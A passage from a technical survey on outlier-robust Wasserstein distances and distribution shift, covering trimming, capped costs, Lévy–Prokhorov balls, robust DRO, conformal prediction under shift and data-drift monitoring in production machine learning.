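If ε is the fraction trimmed from each distribution, the trimmed distance is zero for every p whenever the total variation between the distributions is at most ε, so trimming can hide a real shift. Raising the standard deviation of a standard normal distribution by 5% gives a total variation of 2.4%, and raising its mean by 0.05 gives 2.0%. Trimming 2.5% from each distribution reduces the distance to zero in both cases, so a monitoring system that trims this much would not detect either shift, even with unlimited data.

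Trimming also breaks the triangle inequality. Let A have all its mass at 0, let B have 1% of its mass at 100, and let C have 2% there, with the rest at 0. With ε = 0.01, the trimmed distance is zero from A to B and from B to C. The trimmed W1 from A to C is about 1, because trimming can remove only half of C's mass at 100.

The trimmed distance with a fixed ε is therefore a poor measure of gradual change. In the failed experiment with mixed digits, each intermediate dataset replaced about 5% of the images with digits rotated by about 55 degrees. With ε = 0.05, every step would have a trimmed distance of about zero, even though the steps together cover the whole rotation. A weaker triangle inequality holds if we also add the trimmed shares. The distance from A to C with 2% trimmed, which is zero here, is at most the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C with 1% trimmed from each.

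### Capping the ground distance

Mukherjee and colleagues proposed another approach in 2021, which limits how much any one move can cost. They replace the ground distance d with

d_c(x, x′) = min{ d(x, x′), c }

for some cap c, and compute W1 as usual. Ma and colleagues, who write the cap as 2λ, prove that the result is a proper distance. The main step is to check that d_c obeys the triangle inequality. If either leg of a detour reaches the cap, the detour costs at least c, and no direct move costs more than that. If neither leg does, the inequality for d applies. The capped distance is also finite for every pair of distributions, including those with no mean.

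With a cap of 1, the 1,000-point example gives these values:

| Order | One point moves 100 | Ten points move 100 | Every point moves 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| W2 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| W∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If distances are capped at c, a share ε of outliers adds at most ε·c to W1, wherever the outliers are. For higher orders the limit is ε^(1/p)·c, so the cap bounds the influence of outliers but does not stop it from growing with p. Raghvendra and colleagues criticise capping for this reason.

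Capping and trimming are closely related for W1. A plan can move mass at its usual cost or leave it behind at a price of c per unit, so

capped W1 = min over ε of { (1 − ε) · W_1^ε + c·ε }

With a cap, we choose the penalty per unit of mass left behind and the data determine how much is left behind, whereas with trimming we choose that amount directly. In the hospital example, any cap between 2 and 30 leaves behind exactly the unusual 1%. A cap of 5 gives 1.98 + 0.05 = 2.03, compared with an ordinary W1 of 2.28.

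A cap is one form of unbalanced transport, which allows the plan to differ from the source and target but penalizes the mismatch. The most studied penalty is a KL divergence, which works well with Sinkhorn's algorithm and acts as a softer cap. If a small share ε of the mass lies a distance D from everything else and the penalty has strength τ, the outliers add about ετ(1 − exp(−D/τ)). This is close to εD when D is much smaller than τ, and it levels off at ετ as D grows.

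The cap has to be larger than the distances that sampling alone produces. In the earlier 70-dimensional example, even nearest neighbours in the two samples were typically more than 8 apart. With a cap of 8, nearly every move counts as a distance of 8, so the capped distance is close to 8 whether or not there is a shift.

### Experiments with a cap

Ma and colleagues repeated their location-estimation test with a cap of 10. The table shows the bias for samples of 1,000 points. The parameters are off by 1 for "small" outliers and by 4 for "large" ones.

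| Contamination | Ordinary W1 | Capped W1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 10%, small outliers | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| 10%, large outliers | 0.100 | 0.013 |
| 20%, small outliers | 0.172 | 0.081 |
| 20%, large outliers | 0.195 | 0.017 |

The cap works best against large outliers, since small ones may lie within the range of the clean data. It does almost no harm when there is no contamination. For 100 points from a Cauchy distribution, it reduced the bias from 1.55 to 0.046. These results somewhat favour the method, because Ma and colleagues chose the cap that performed well across these same simulations. They also describe a way to choose the cap from the data.

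They then trained image generators on pictures of clothing that included photographic negatives as outliers, and used a separate classifier to count how many of 1,000 generated images were normal. With 3,000 negatives in the training data, 94.1% of the generated images were normal for an ordinary Wasserstein GAN and 98.2% for one with a capped distance. With 6,000 negatives, the figures were 89.0% and 97.5%.

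In a test on synthetic data with 10% outliers, a generator based on trimming did better with ε = 0.25 than with ε = 0.07, as expected, because trimming 7% cannot remove all the outliers. Ma and colleagues conclude that trimming needs a rule for choosing ε and say they know of none. They overlook the rule based on the bend in Nietert and colleagues' curve, although it has been proved only for well-separated outliers.

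### A partial distance that is still a metric

Raghvendra and colleagues wanted a distance that keeps W2's sensitivity to small geometric differences, resists outliers and obeys the triangle inequality. They let the share left behind depend on how far the rest has to move. Let W_{p,1−ε} be the lowest cost of moving only a share 1 − ε of the mass, without rescaling. For a chosen constant b, their robust partial distance is

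Π(μ, ν) = the smallest ε for which W_{p,1−ε}(μ, ν) ≤ b·ε

If Π is 0.05, we can leave out 5% of the mass and move the rest at a transport cost of at most 0.05b. With b = 0, no mass can move, so Π is the total variation. As b grows, b·Π approaches W_p. The paper scales the data so that no two points are more than 1 apart.

The triangle inequality holds because the allowed cost grows with the share left behind. Suppose one plan takes μ to κ and leaves a share ε₁ behind, and another takes κ to ν and leaves ε₂. At least 1 − ε₁ − ε₂ of κ's mass takes part in both plans. By joining the plans through that mass, we can move all but ε₁ + ε₂ of μ to ν. The triangle inequality for W_p limits the cost to bε₁ + bε₂, which is the cost allowed for leaving behind a share of ε₁ + ε₂.

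Π is robust to outliers because it never exceeds the total variation distance. Replacing a share δ of ν with outliers changes ν by at most δ in total variation, and so by at most δ in Π. By the triangle inequality, the Π distance from ν to any other distribution also changes by at most δ. When the data space has diameter 1, outliers with 1% of the mass can increase W2 by as much as 0.1, but Π by at most 0.01.

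Π still depends heavily on b. In the 1,000-point example with p = 2 and b = 1, Π is 0.001 for the single outlier and 0.095 for the uniform move of 0.1. With b = 100, it is about 0.001 for both.

### Sampling error of the partial distance

Leaving mass behind also reduces sampling error. In the coin example, the surplus of heads or tails gave W2 an error of order n^(−1/4). Π can leave that surplus behind, so its error is of order n^(−1/2) for every p. Raghvendra and colleagues ran simulations with this kind of two-point distribution and up to a million samples, and found that Π with p = 2 and b = 1 approached zero much faster than W2.

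For general distributions on a bounded region of k-dimensional space with k ≥ 2, they prove rates, up to logarithms, of

- n^(−1/k) if p ≤ k/2
- n^(−p/(p(k+2) − k)) if p > k/2.

In two dimensions with p = 2, the rate is n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/4) for W2. The proof matches as much mass as possible inside grid cells of side about n^(−1/3), then matches the remaining mass inside larger and larger cells, up to a side of about n^(−1/6). The mass still unmatched is of order n^(−1/3), and so is the W2 distance between the matched parts.

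In ten dimensions, the rate for p = 2 is n^(−1/10), the same as for ordinary W2, so the partial distance helps little with high-dimensional data. The improvement in low dimensions matters mainly for data with gaps, because even W∞ converges at nearly n^(−1/2) in two dimensions for the well-behaved densities that García Trillos and Slepčev studied.

Raghvendra and colleagues tested the distance on image retrieval. For each of 50 query images, they ranked 2,000 labelled images by distance and counted how many of the closest ones had the right label. They repeated the test with added noise, with shifted images or colours, and with both. On handwritten digits, W2 did better than W1 when the images had moved up by two pixels, but worse when the only change was added noise. The partial distance with b = 1 did better than W1, W2 and total variation when the images had both the noise and the shift.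 On CIFAR-10, b = 0.1 gave better results than W1. Users therefore have to tune b for their application, just as they would have to tune ε or the cap.

### Robust optimization with outliers in the data

Outliers cause a further problem in Wasserstein DRO because they move the centre of the ball. If 1% of the training data lie 1,000 away from where they should be, the clean distribution is at a W1 distance of about 10 from the observed one, and a W2 distance of about 100. An ordinary ball needs at least that radius to contain the clean distribution, and the required radius grows without limit as the outliers move farther away. Such a ball also lets every clean point move by 10 or 100, so the model is chosen to withstand much larger shifts than expected.

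Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, replace the ball with the set of all distributions ν that satisfy two conditions:

- The trimmed distance W_p^ε from the observed data to ν is at most r. (This version doesn't rescale the mass after trimming.)
- The variance of ν is limited in every direction.

The first condition alone allows ν to have a share ε of its mass anywhere, so the worst-case loss could still be infinite. The second condition excludes distributions whose mass lies too far out.

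Nietert and colleagues measure success by excess risk, which is how much more the chosen model loses on the clean distribution than the best model does. For the W1 version, with variances of at most 1, the excess risk is at most a constant times

L · ( r + √(kε) )

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss. With r = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and k = 10, this is 0.42L before the constant, however far away the outliers are. For ordinary Wasserstein DRO, there are simple regression problems in which the excess risk grows without limit. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on L(r + √(kε)) by more than a constant factor for all Lipschitz losses.

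Further assumptions tighten the bound. If the clean data have Gaussian-like tails, √(kε) becomes ε·√(k + log(1/ε)), which is about 0.04 in this example. If the best model's loss depends on only one linear combination of the data, as in linear regression, k becomes 1. The W2 version has a weaker guarantee because, with only the limit on variance, its bound contains a term of order √k that does not shrink as ε goes to zero.

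The dual explains how the method ignores outliers. For each observed point z, define

v(z) = sup_z′ [ ℓ(z′) − λ₁·|z′ − z₀|² − λ₂·|z′ − z|^p ]

where z₀ is a robust estimate of the mean. The λ₂ term is the usual penalty for moving a point, and the λ₁ term penalises positions far from the centre. Ordinary DRO has no λ₁ term and averages v over all the data, but the robust version averages only the highest 1 − ε share of the values. For a distant outlier, every z′ is far from either z or z₀, so v(z) tends to be very low and falls in the part that the average leaves out. For many common losses, the whole problem is a convex program that standard software can solve.

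In one experiment, Nietert and colleagues fitted a ten-dimensional linear regression to between 10 and 100 points. They multiplied the inputs of 10% of the points by 8 and their outputs by −64, then added 0.1 to every output. Excess risk was low when the method assumed an outlier fraction ε of 10% or 20%, but not when it assumed none, so overestimating ε was much safer than ignoring the outliers. To match the best guarantee, the user must know the radius and either ε or the limit on variance, up to a constant factor.

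Nietert and colleagues show that cleaning the data first and then using an ordinary Wasserstein ball would give an equally good bound if the cleaning step found the closest distribution with limited variance. However, they know of no efficient algorithm for that step, and when they used a practical filter instead, the resulting risk was far from optimal.

### Trimming errors and trimming patients

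All these methods choose which points to discard by distance, regardless of why the points are far away. In the hospital example, trimming 1% reduces W_p to 2 for every p, and the bend in Nietert and colleagues' curve is in the same place, whether the unusual images are black frames or patients with a rare heart defect. If they are patients, the trimmed distance leaves them out entirely.

Trimming can remove valid data and leave errors behind even when the error rate is estimated correctly. Suppose 1% of the images are errors that would have to move 5, and another 0.5% are valid patient images that would have to move 30. Trimming 1% discards the images that would move farthest, so it removes all the patient images and only half of the errors. Capping the distance at 10 keeps the patient images but counts each as moving 10 instead of 30.

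The discarded points are easy to list. Trimming 1% of a sample of 10,000 images from the new hospital discards 100, few enough for a cardiologist to review. If the hospital knows which patients belong to a rare group, it can also compute the trimmed distance separately within each group, so that no group loses more than a fraction ε of its data.

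## Can small movements and outliers be bounded separately?

The Lévy–Prokhorov (LP) discrepancy sets separate limits on small movements and outliers. Many real shifts combine the two. For example, a new hospital's scanner may change every image slightly, while a broken probe ruins a few of them. A W∞ ball lets every point move a little but excludes even one distant outlier, while a total variation ball allows a few outliers but can exclude a tiny move of every point.

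### The Lévy–Prokhorov discrepancy

Choose a distance s within which mass can move freely. The discrepancy is the smallest share of mass that has to move farther than s:

LP_s(μ, ν) = inf_π π( d(x, x′) > s )

Yuri Prokhorov's original metric, from 1956, generalises an earlier one by Paul Lévy and has no free parameter. It is the smallest s for which LP_s ≤ s, so s is both a distance and a share of mass. Using a separate number for each lets us choose the two limits independently.

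With s = 0.1 in the earlier example of 1,000 points at 0, LP_s is 0.001 if one point moves 100, 0.01 if ten points do, and 0 if every point moves 0.1. An outlier has the same effect whether it moves 100 or 1,000,000. But the cutoff at s is abrupt. With s = 0.09, moving every point 0.1 gives an LP_s of 1.

The discrepancy is also less sensitive to tails than W∞. For the Gaussian stretched by 5%, W∞ was infinite, but LP_0.1 is only about 0.0009. If one reading in a thousand can move any distance, the rest need to move at most 0.1.

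LP_s ≤ ε exactly when the trimmed W∞ is at most s after trimming a share ε from each distribution. LP_s gives a sharper error bound than W_p. If labels stay fixed and every correctly classified source point has a margin above s, the error rate rises by at most LP_s. In the earlier case with a margin of 1, where 99.9% of the mass moved 0.5 and the rest moved 10, this bound is 0.001, compared with 0.35 for the best bound from W1, W2 or W3.

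### A local step and a global step

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that LP_s(μ, ν) ≤ ε exactly when we can get from μ to ν in two steps:

1. Move from μ to some distribution κ with W∞(μ, κ) ≤ s.
2. Change κ into ν with TV(κ, ν) ≤ ε.

Suppose first that both steps are possible. We can join their couplings through κ into one coupling from μ to ν. The second step moves at most a share ε of the mass. The rest moves only in the first step, by at most s, so the joined coupling moves at most a share ε of the mass farther than s.

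Conversely, if LP_s(μ, ν) ≤ ε, some coupling moves at most a share ε of the mass farther than s. If we make only the moves of length s or less and leave the remaining mass where it is, we get a distribution κ, and no mass has moved more than s. The longer moves then turn κ into ν, so the total variation between κ and ν is at most ε.

The LP ball reduces to the W∞ ball of radius s when ε = 0, since there is no second step, and to the total variation ball of radius ε when s = 0, since there is no first step. When both are positive, an adversary can choose points with total probability at most ε and replace them with any others, while each remaining point moves by at most s.

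### Conformal prediction

Aolaritei and colleagues use the LP ball to protect conformal prediction, a method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers. The set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. For a classifier and a coverage of 90%, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives the label.
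2. Compute the score of the true label for each of 999 examples that the model did not train on. These are the calibration examples.
3. Take the 900th smallest of these scores as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most the threshold.

If the new example comes from the same distribution, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 900, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model gives large sets.

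A shift breaks the argument about ranks. But coverage depends on the data only through the scores, so we can study the shift in the one-dimensional distribution of scores. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, two examples within s of each other have scores within L·s, so LP_s ≤ ε for the data implies LP_{Ls} ≤ ε for the scores. A continuous score on a compact space is not always Lipschitz, although Aolaritei and colleagues suggest that it is. For example, the square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but its slope is unbounded near 0.

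### The worst case has a simple formula

From here on, s limits how far the scores move. Let F(q) be the share of source scores that are at most q, which is the coverage of the threshold q without a shift. The lowest coverage that any shift in the LP ball can cause is

F(q − s) − ε

A share F(q − s) of the source scores lies at or below q − s. All but a share ε of the total mass moves by at most s, so at least F(q − s) − ε of the mass ends at or below q. An adversary can reach this bound by raising every score by s and then lifting a share ε from at or below q to above it.

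To guarantee a coverage of β, we need F(q − s) to be at least β + ε. The lowest threshold that achieves this is

(β + ε)-quantile of the source scores + s

This is also the worst-case β-quantile, because any lower threshold has coverage below β for some shift in the ball.

The table applies both formulas to a target coverage of 90%, with s = 0.02 and ε = 0.03.

| Source scores | Ordinary threshold | Its worst-case coverage | Robust threshold |
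|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 85.0% | 0.95 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.30 | 86.8% | 2.68 |

Allowing for small movements of up to s always raises the threshold by s. Allowing for a fraction ε of outliers raises it by 0.03 for the uniform scores but by 0.36 for the exponential ones, because exponential scores are sparse in the tail. If ε reaches 10%, no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage.

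The guarantee assumes that the prediction sets miss every case in the share ε. If those cases are patients with a rare heart defect, overall coverage can be 90% even though the sets never contain the right answer for them.

### From formulas to calibration sets

In practice, we know the source scores only from the calibration examples. With 999 examples and ε = 0.03, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 900th smallest score as its threshold, while Aolaritei and colleagues' corrected threshold is the 931st smallest score plus s. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold for safe planning, taking a higher quantile to allow for ε and adding a distance to allow for s.

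This 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. Even without a shift, the coverage of the 900th smallest of 999 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points and falls below 90% for roughly half of all calibration sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn. For 90% confidence that the coverage is at least 90%, its method adds s to the 964th smallest score.

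They also derive a threshold from Wasserstein DRO. It allows for sampling error by adding a distance instead of using a higher quantile:

(β + ε)-quantile of the calibration scores + s + r

Here the W∞ distance between the sample and its source has only a small chance of exceeding r. For uniform scores, r is about 0.039 and the threshold is 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the first method. But calculating r requires the scores to have a bounded range and a known positive lower limit on their density, the same kind of condition W∞ needed earlier to converge. Few users could justify such a limit, and Long and colleagues recommend the first method as the default.

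Raising the quantile can make the threshold too high when the scores have a long tail. In the paper's simulations without a shift, 1,000 exponential scores gave an average threshold of 2.80 at 95% confidence, 22% above the true 90% quantile.

### Tests on digits, photographs and wildlife cameras

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the LP threshold on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet), with a target coverage of 90%. They added random noise between −u and u to every pixel value of the test images, and replaced a share ε of the test labels with neighbouring ones. The noise is a local change and the wrong labels are a global one. The three settings were:

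| Noise limit u | Wrong labels | s | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 1 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 5% | 2 | 0.05 |

Over 30 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage as the noise and label errors increased, while the LP threshold kept it at 90% or above. An alternative based on the chi-squared divergence, which compares densities as KL does, also kept its coverage. Its prediction sets were about as large as the LP sets on ImageNet and much larger on MNIST, even though the researchers tuned its radius separately for each setting.

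The theory sets s to L·u, but the Lipschitz constants estimated from data were too large to be useful. Aolaritei and colleagues instead used s = 2u throughout because it worked. The results are therefore evidence of how the method performs in practice, but they don't test the proved guarantee. The experiment also favours the LP ball, because the researchers built the shift from exactly the two kinds of change the ball allows and knew the share of wrong labels.

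The test on iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs from automatic cameras, is harder. The test cameras stand in different places from the training cameras. Aolaritei and colleagues tried values of s from 0 to 2 and of ε from 0 to 0.02. Many combinations reached 90% coverage, with a larger s making up for a smaller ε. The smallest sets with that coverage contained about 7 of the 182 possible labels. However, finding those combinations required labelled images from the new cameras.

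### Coverage bounds that use W1

Other researchers bound the loss of coverage by W1 between the source and target scores. Suppose the density of the source scores is at most M, and coverage falls by g. Then a share g of the mass has crossed the threshold. An interval of width w just below the threshold holds at most M·w, so the crossing mass had to move at least g/(2M) on average. This gives W1 ≥ g²/(2M), or

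g ≤ √(2M · W1)

For uniform scores, a W1 of 0.01 allows a loss of 14 percentage points. Suppose 97% of the scores move 0.02 and 3% move as much as 1. W1 can then reach 0.049, which allows a loss of 31 points. The LP formula, with s = 0.02 and ε = 0.03, allows a loss of only 5 points.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, get a smaller bound by averaging the gap over all coverage levels from 0 to 1. On a line, W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, and the average gap is the same area weighted by the source density. So

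average gap ≤ M · W1

For uniform scores and a W1 of 0.01, the coverage gap averaged over all levels is 1 percentage point. The gap at the 90% level can still be 14 points, so a user who wants 90% coverage needs a bound at that level.

The bound also needs the scores of the true labels in the target. When target images are unlabelled, the method uses each image's lowest and highest scores across all labels, since the true label's score must lie between them. It then reweights the calibration examples to make the bound small. A second variant uses the scores of labels drawn from the model's predictions and of labels drawn at random, which usually bracket the true scores but are not guaranteed to. The next table gives coverage and average set size for a target coverage of 90%. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with added corruptions such as fog, at severities from 1 to 5.

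| Calibration | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6%, 24 labels | 78.7%, 3 labels | 29.8%, 3 labels |
| Reweighted, lowest and highest scores | 85.2%, 38 labels | 92.7%, 18 labels | 74.7%, 151 labels |
| Reweighted, model and random labels | 88.2%, 46 labels | 94.8%, 29 labels | 84.0%, 266 labels |
| Ideal threshold for the target | 90.0%, 52 labels | 89.8%, 11 labels | 89.7%, 339 labels |

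Reweighting recovered most of the lost coverage without target labels. The LP threshold can't do this unless someone supplies s and ε. At severity 1, reweighting overcorrected and made the sets larger than necessary. At severity 5, even the ideal threshold produces sets containing about a third of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so shrinking them requires a better classifier.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) does change the model, training it to reduce a W1 bound on the coverage gap. The method separates the effects of shifts in the inputs from those of shifts in the relationship between inputs and labels. On six datasets, it cut the gap to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds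 the same average gap as Correia and Louizos. It assumes that the score is Lipschitz in the input for every label, though its procedures don't require the Lipschitz constant.

Two papers from May 2026 look beyond average coverage. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* studies coverage at each individual input, and bounds its average gap over the target inputs by

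√(2κM) · ( η·W1(μ, ν) + 1/4 )

Here M is an upper bound on the score density at every input, κ is the score's Lipschitz constant in the label, and W1 is the distance on inputs and labels jointly. The constant η has to link this joint distance to the distances between label distributions at the same input. Such an η may not exist if the optimal coupling moves every input. The term 1/4 is also a problem, because with κ = M = 1 the bound is 35 percentage points even when there is no shift. This term comes from replacing √w with w + 1/4. Applying Jensen's inequality to the average of the square roots instead gives √(2κMη·W1), which is never larger and goes to zero as W1 does.

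Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, measure distance on the coverage scale. If all examples are independent and the scores are continuous, the coverage of a randomly drawn calibration set follows a beta distribution that doesn't depend on the model or the data. They use Wasserstein distances from this distribution to bound both the loss of average coverage and the chance of drawing a bad calibration set. The framework also allows calibration examples that depend on one another, as in a time series. Coverage lies between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of outliers. Changing a share ε of the test scores changes the coverage of any threshold by at most ε.

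### Learning a distribution despite both kinds of corruption

So far, only the target data have shifted, but the training data can also be corrupted by both small movements and outliers. Nietert and colleagues (2024) let an adversary change a share ε of the samples arbitrarily and move the rest by an average distance of at most r. This limits the average move, as in W1, rather than the longest move, as in the LP ball.

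The aim is to recover the clean distribution. In k dimensions this takes a great many samples, so they also ask for accuracy after projecting the data onto any j dimensions. With unlimited data, the W1 error of the best method is of order

(outlier term) + r

The outlier term depends on the tails of the clean data. The table gives it for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

| Clean data | Outlier term | j = 1 | j = 100 |
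|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √j · ε^(1/2) | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Fourth moment at most 1 in every direction | √j · ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| Gaussian-like tails | √j · ε · √log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.21 |

No method can do better by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. The term r is unavoidable because an adversary could shift the whole dataset by r without being detected. Unlike the outlier term, r doesn't grow with the number of dimensions.

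Either kind of corruption is easy to handle alone. If there are only local moves, the observed sample is the best estimate. A standard filter removes enough outliers when there are no local moves and the clean data vary about equally in every direction. To handle both, the proof counts the longest local moves, a share τ of the mass, as outliers. The remaining moves have a root mean square length of order r/√τ, so the local corruption is small enough in W2 for a filter based on variances to work.

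The filter looks for directions in which the data vary too much and randomly removes points that lie far out in those directions, until the excess variance is small. It runs in polynomial time and, for clean data with bounded variance, achieves the first row of the table plus r and a sampling error of order

j√k · n^(−1/max(j, 2))

up to logarithms. For one-dimensional projections, the sampling error therefore shrinks like n^(−1/2) however many dimensions the data have. The result holds with probability at least 2/3.

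Earlier work on outlier-robust DRO lacked this efficient cleaning step. After filtering, an ordinary W1 ball around the cleaned data is enough. If the loss depends on only j linear combinations of the data, the radius only has to cover the error in j dimensions, even if the clean distribution lies outside the ball.

The algorithm isn't ready to use as published. It stops as soon as the excess variance is below 10^10 · (ε + r²/ε). With ε = 0.01, this threshold is at least 100 million, while the clean data has a variance of at most 1 in every direction. On most datasets, the algorithm would leave every outlier untouched. The constants make the proof work, but a practical version would need much smaller ones.

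### Setting the two limits

Nietert and colleagues' filter takes both ε and r as inputs, and the LP threshold needs s and ε. The source of the shift sometimes suggests values for these. A manufacturer may know how far a sensor can drift, and an audit of a few hundred labels can estimate the share of wrong ones. We still have to convert the drift from a change in the data into a change in the score, and the MNIST and ImageNet experiments show that a worst-case Lipschitz constant is a poor guide for this.

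Long and colleagues list three options: prior knowledge, extra validation data, or trying a range of values to see how much must be given up for protection. If the scores have density f near the threshold, raising ε by 0.01 raises the threshold by about 0.01/f. For the exponential scores in the earlier table, that is about 0.14, the same increase as raising s by 0.14.

With samples from both distributions, we can compute the whole trade-off. For each s, we link every source point to the target points within s, as in the search for W∞, and find the largest one-to-one matching. The unmatched share is LP_s between the two samples. In the hospital example, it is at most 1% from s = 2 onwards but doesn't reach zero until s = 30, so s = 2 and ε = 0.01 is a natural choice. In high-dimensional data, even nearest neighbours can be farther apart than s, so this method fails, as does a low cap on the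 ground distance. Matching scores instead of the points themselves avoids the problem.

But matching the scores of true labels requires labelled target data, and a team with enough of it could calibrate on it directly. The curve is more useful for shifts that have already happened. A supplier with labelled images from ten hospitals could compute it for each one and choose values of s and ε that would have covered all ten. An eleventh hospital would then have a guarantee if its shift is no worse than theirs.

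## Which order do machine-learning applications use?

Most applications use W1 or W2. The choice usually follows from the loss, the algorithm or convention, and few applications do anything about outliers.

### Monitoring single features

Teams that run models in production detect drift, or distribution shift over time, by comparing recent inputs with training data. According to *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026), the dominant tool in industry is the Population Stability Index (PSI), not a Wasserstein distance. PSI sorts values into bins and adds the KL divergences between the two binned distributions in both directions. Its usual thresholds are 0.10 and 0.25.

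W1 is a common alternative for numerical features. Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift*, the manual for an open-source monitoring library, lists W1 as the default for columns with more than 1,000 values. The library divides W1 by the feature's standard deviation, so that features in different units have comparable scores, and reports drift when the score reaches 0.1. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists a normalised Wasserstein distance among its measures for tabular data.

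For columns of up to 1,000 values, Evidently AI's library defaults to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. For larger columns, it switches to a different default. The company's *Which test is the best?* (2022) explains the switch and compares five measures on artificially shifted features. With more than 100,000 values, KS detected a shift when every value rose by just 0.5% of the feature's mean. With 100,000 values, the population stability index (PSI) detected only shifts above 10%. W1 was less sensitive than KS but more sensitive than PSI.

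A calculation for normally distributed features leads to the same conclusion. With 1,000 values in each sample, KS detects shifts in the mean as small as about 0.15 standard deviations. With 100,000 values, it detects shifts of about 0.015, which may be too small to matter. The W1 threshold stays at 0.1 standard deviations whatever the sample size. But when there is no shift, the normalised W1 between two samples of n values averages about 1.8/√n. This average is 0.06 for samples of 1,000 values and reaches the threshold when samples have about 330 values, so W1 would often give false alarms on small samples.

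For one-dimensional data, sorting the values is enough to compute the distance for any p, so computation is no reason to prefer W1. W1 is simple to interpret, as the average number of standard deviations a value has to move, and it is less sensitive to outliers. Ignoring sampling error, one bad value in 1,000 has to be off by 100 standard deviations to raise W1 to 0.1, while 3.2 standard deviations are enough to raise W2 to the same level.

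Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide a shift. Suppose the reference sample has 1,000 values, of which 999 come from a standard normal distribution and one is an erroneous value of 1,000. Its standard deviation is about 32. If the new data have no outliers but have shifted by 1, W1 is about 2, and the normalised distance is only about 0.06.

DataEval, another library, divides W1 by the distance between the training and validation data instead. It reports drift if this ratio exceeds 1.4 for any feature. When the training and validation data come from the same distribution, the distance between them is only sampling error, so some ratios will exceed 1.4 by chance. With hundreds of embedding features, false alarms seem likely.

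Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, average the normalised distances over all features, weighting each by its importance to the classifier, so a large drift in a feature that the classifier hardly uses has little effect. They tested this on a year of network traffic with more than 100 classes, retraining the classifier after each alarm. The retrained classifier became much more accurate than a copy that was never retrained. This shows that retraining helped, but not that timing it by the alarms was better than using a fixed schedule.

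### Monitoring predictions

A model's predictions can reveal changes in the relationships between features that distances on single features miss. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) gives an example with a model that predicts xz + y + z. In the reference data, the three rows (x, y, z) are (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3). In the new data they are (3, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1). Each feature still takes the values 1, 2 and 3, so the W1 distance for each feature is zero. The predictions change from 3, 8 and 15 to 9, 8 and 6, and the W1 distance between them is 3.

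Shanbhag and colleagues prefer W1 for predictions partly because it has the same units as the predictions. In a simulated salary model, they introduced a bug that misread one town's name on the second of three days. W1 measured the resulting drift as about $7,000. The difference between means is also in dollars, but it can be zero when some predictions rise and others fall. They divided the W1 drift among features and days using Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could change. This correctly attributed most of the drift to the location feature on the second day, where the bug was.

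A distance computed on a model's predictions stays at zero if an input changes without affecting the output, even when the change makes that output wrong.

### Explaining a distance

Naumann and colleagues let the user choose p in their method for attributing a Wasserstein distance to features. The method divides the distance among pairs of matched points, then divides each pair's share among the features. With straight-line distance, a feature's part is proportional to the squared difference between the two points in that feature. If the points differ by 3 in one feature and by 1 in another, the features get 90% and 10% of the pair's share.

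To test the attributions, the researchers ranked the features and computed W_p twice, once with only the top features and once without them. The score is the difference between the two distances, averaged over different numbers of top features, so a higher score means a better ranking. They used six tabular datasets, and the table gives the scores for one, a robot dataset with 90 features.

| Ranking method | W1 | W2 | W10 |
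|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in feature means | 0.06 | 0.64 | 4.81 |
| Distances in the coupling, without extra weight for long moves | 1.48 | 1.17 | −0.68 |
| Change in W_p when one feature is removed | 1.48 | 1.73 | 8.29 |
| Naumann and colleagues' method | 1.48 | 1.73 | 8.33 |

For W1, three of the methods tie. For W10, a ranking based on ordinary distances does worse than no ranking, because a few long moves determine W10 and they involve different features. Removing features one at a time works nearly as well as the new method, but requires solving a new transport problem for each feature. The test measures how faithfully a ranking explains W_p, not which p describes the shift best.

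In a second experiment, the researchers checked whether W2 attributions recover real movements. They took air-quality, electricity and household-appliance measurements a few hours apart, hid which readings came from the same day, and compared the attributions with the true squared movement in each feature. For appliance readings six hours apart, the similarity was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the difference in means. For electricity it was 0.88, below the 0.94 from weighting every feature equally. The optimal coupling pairs readings to minimize the total squared movement, and in the electricity data those pairs apparently differed from the real ones.

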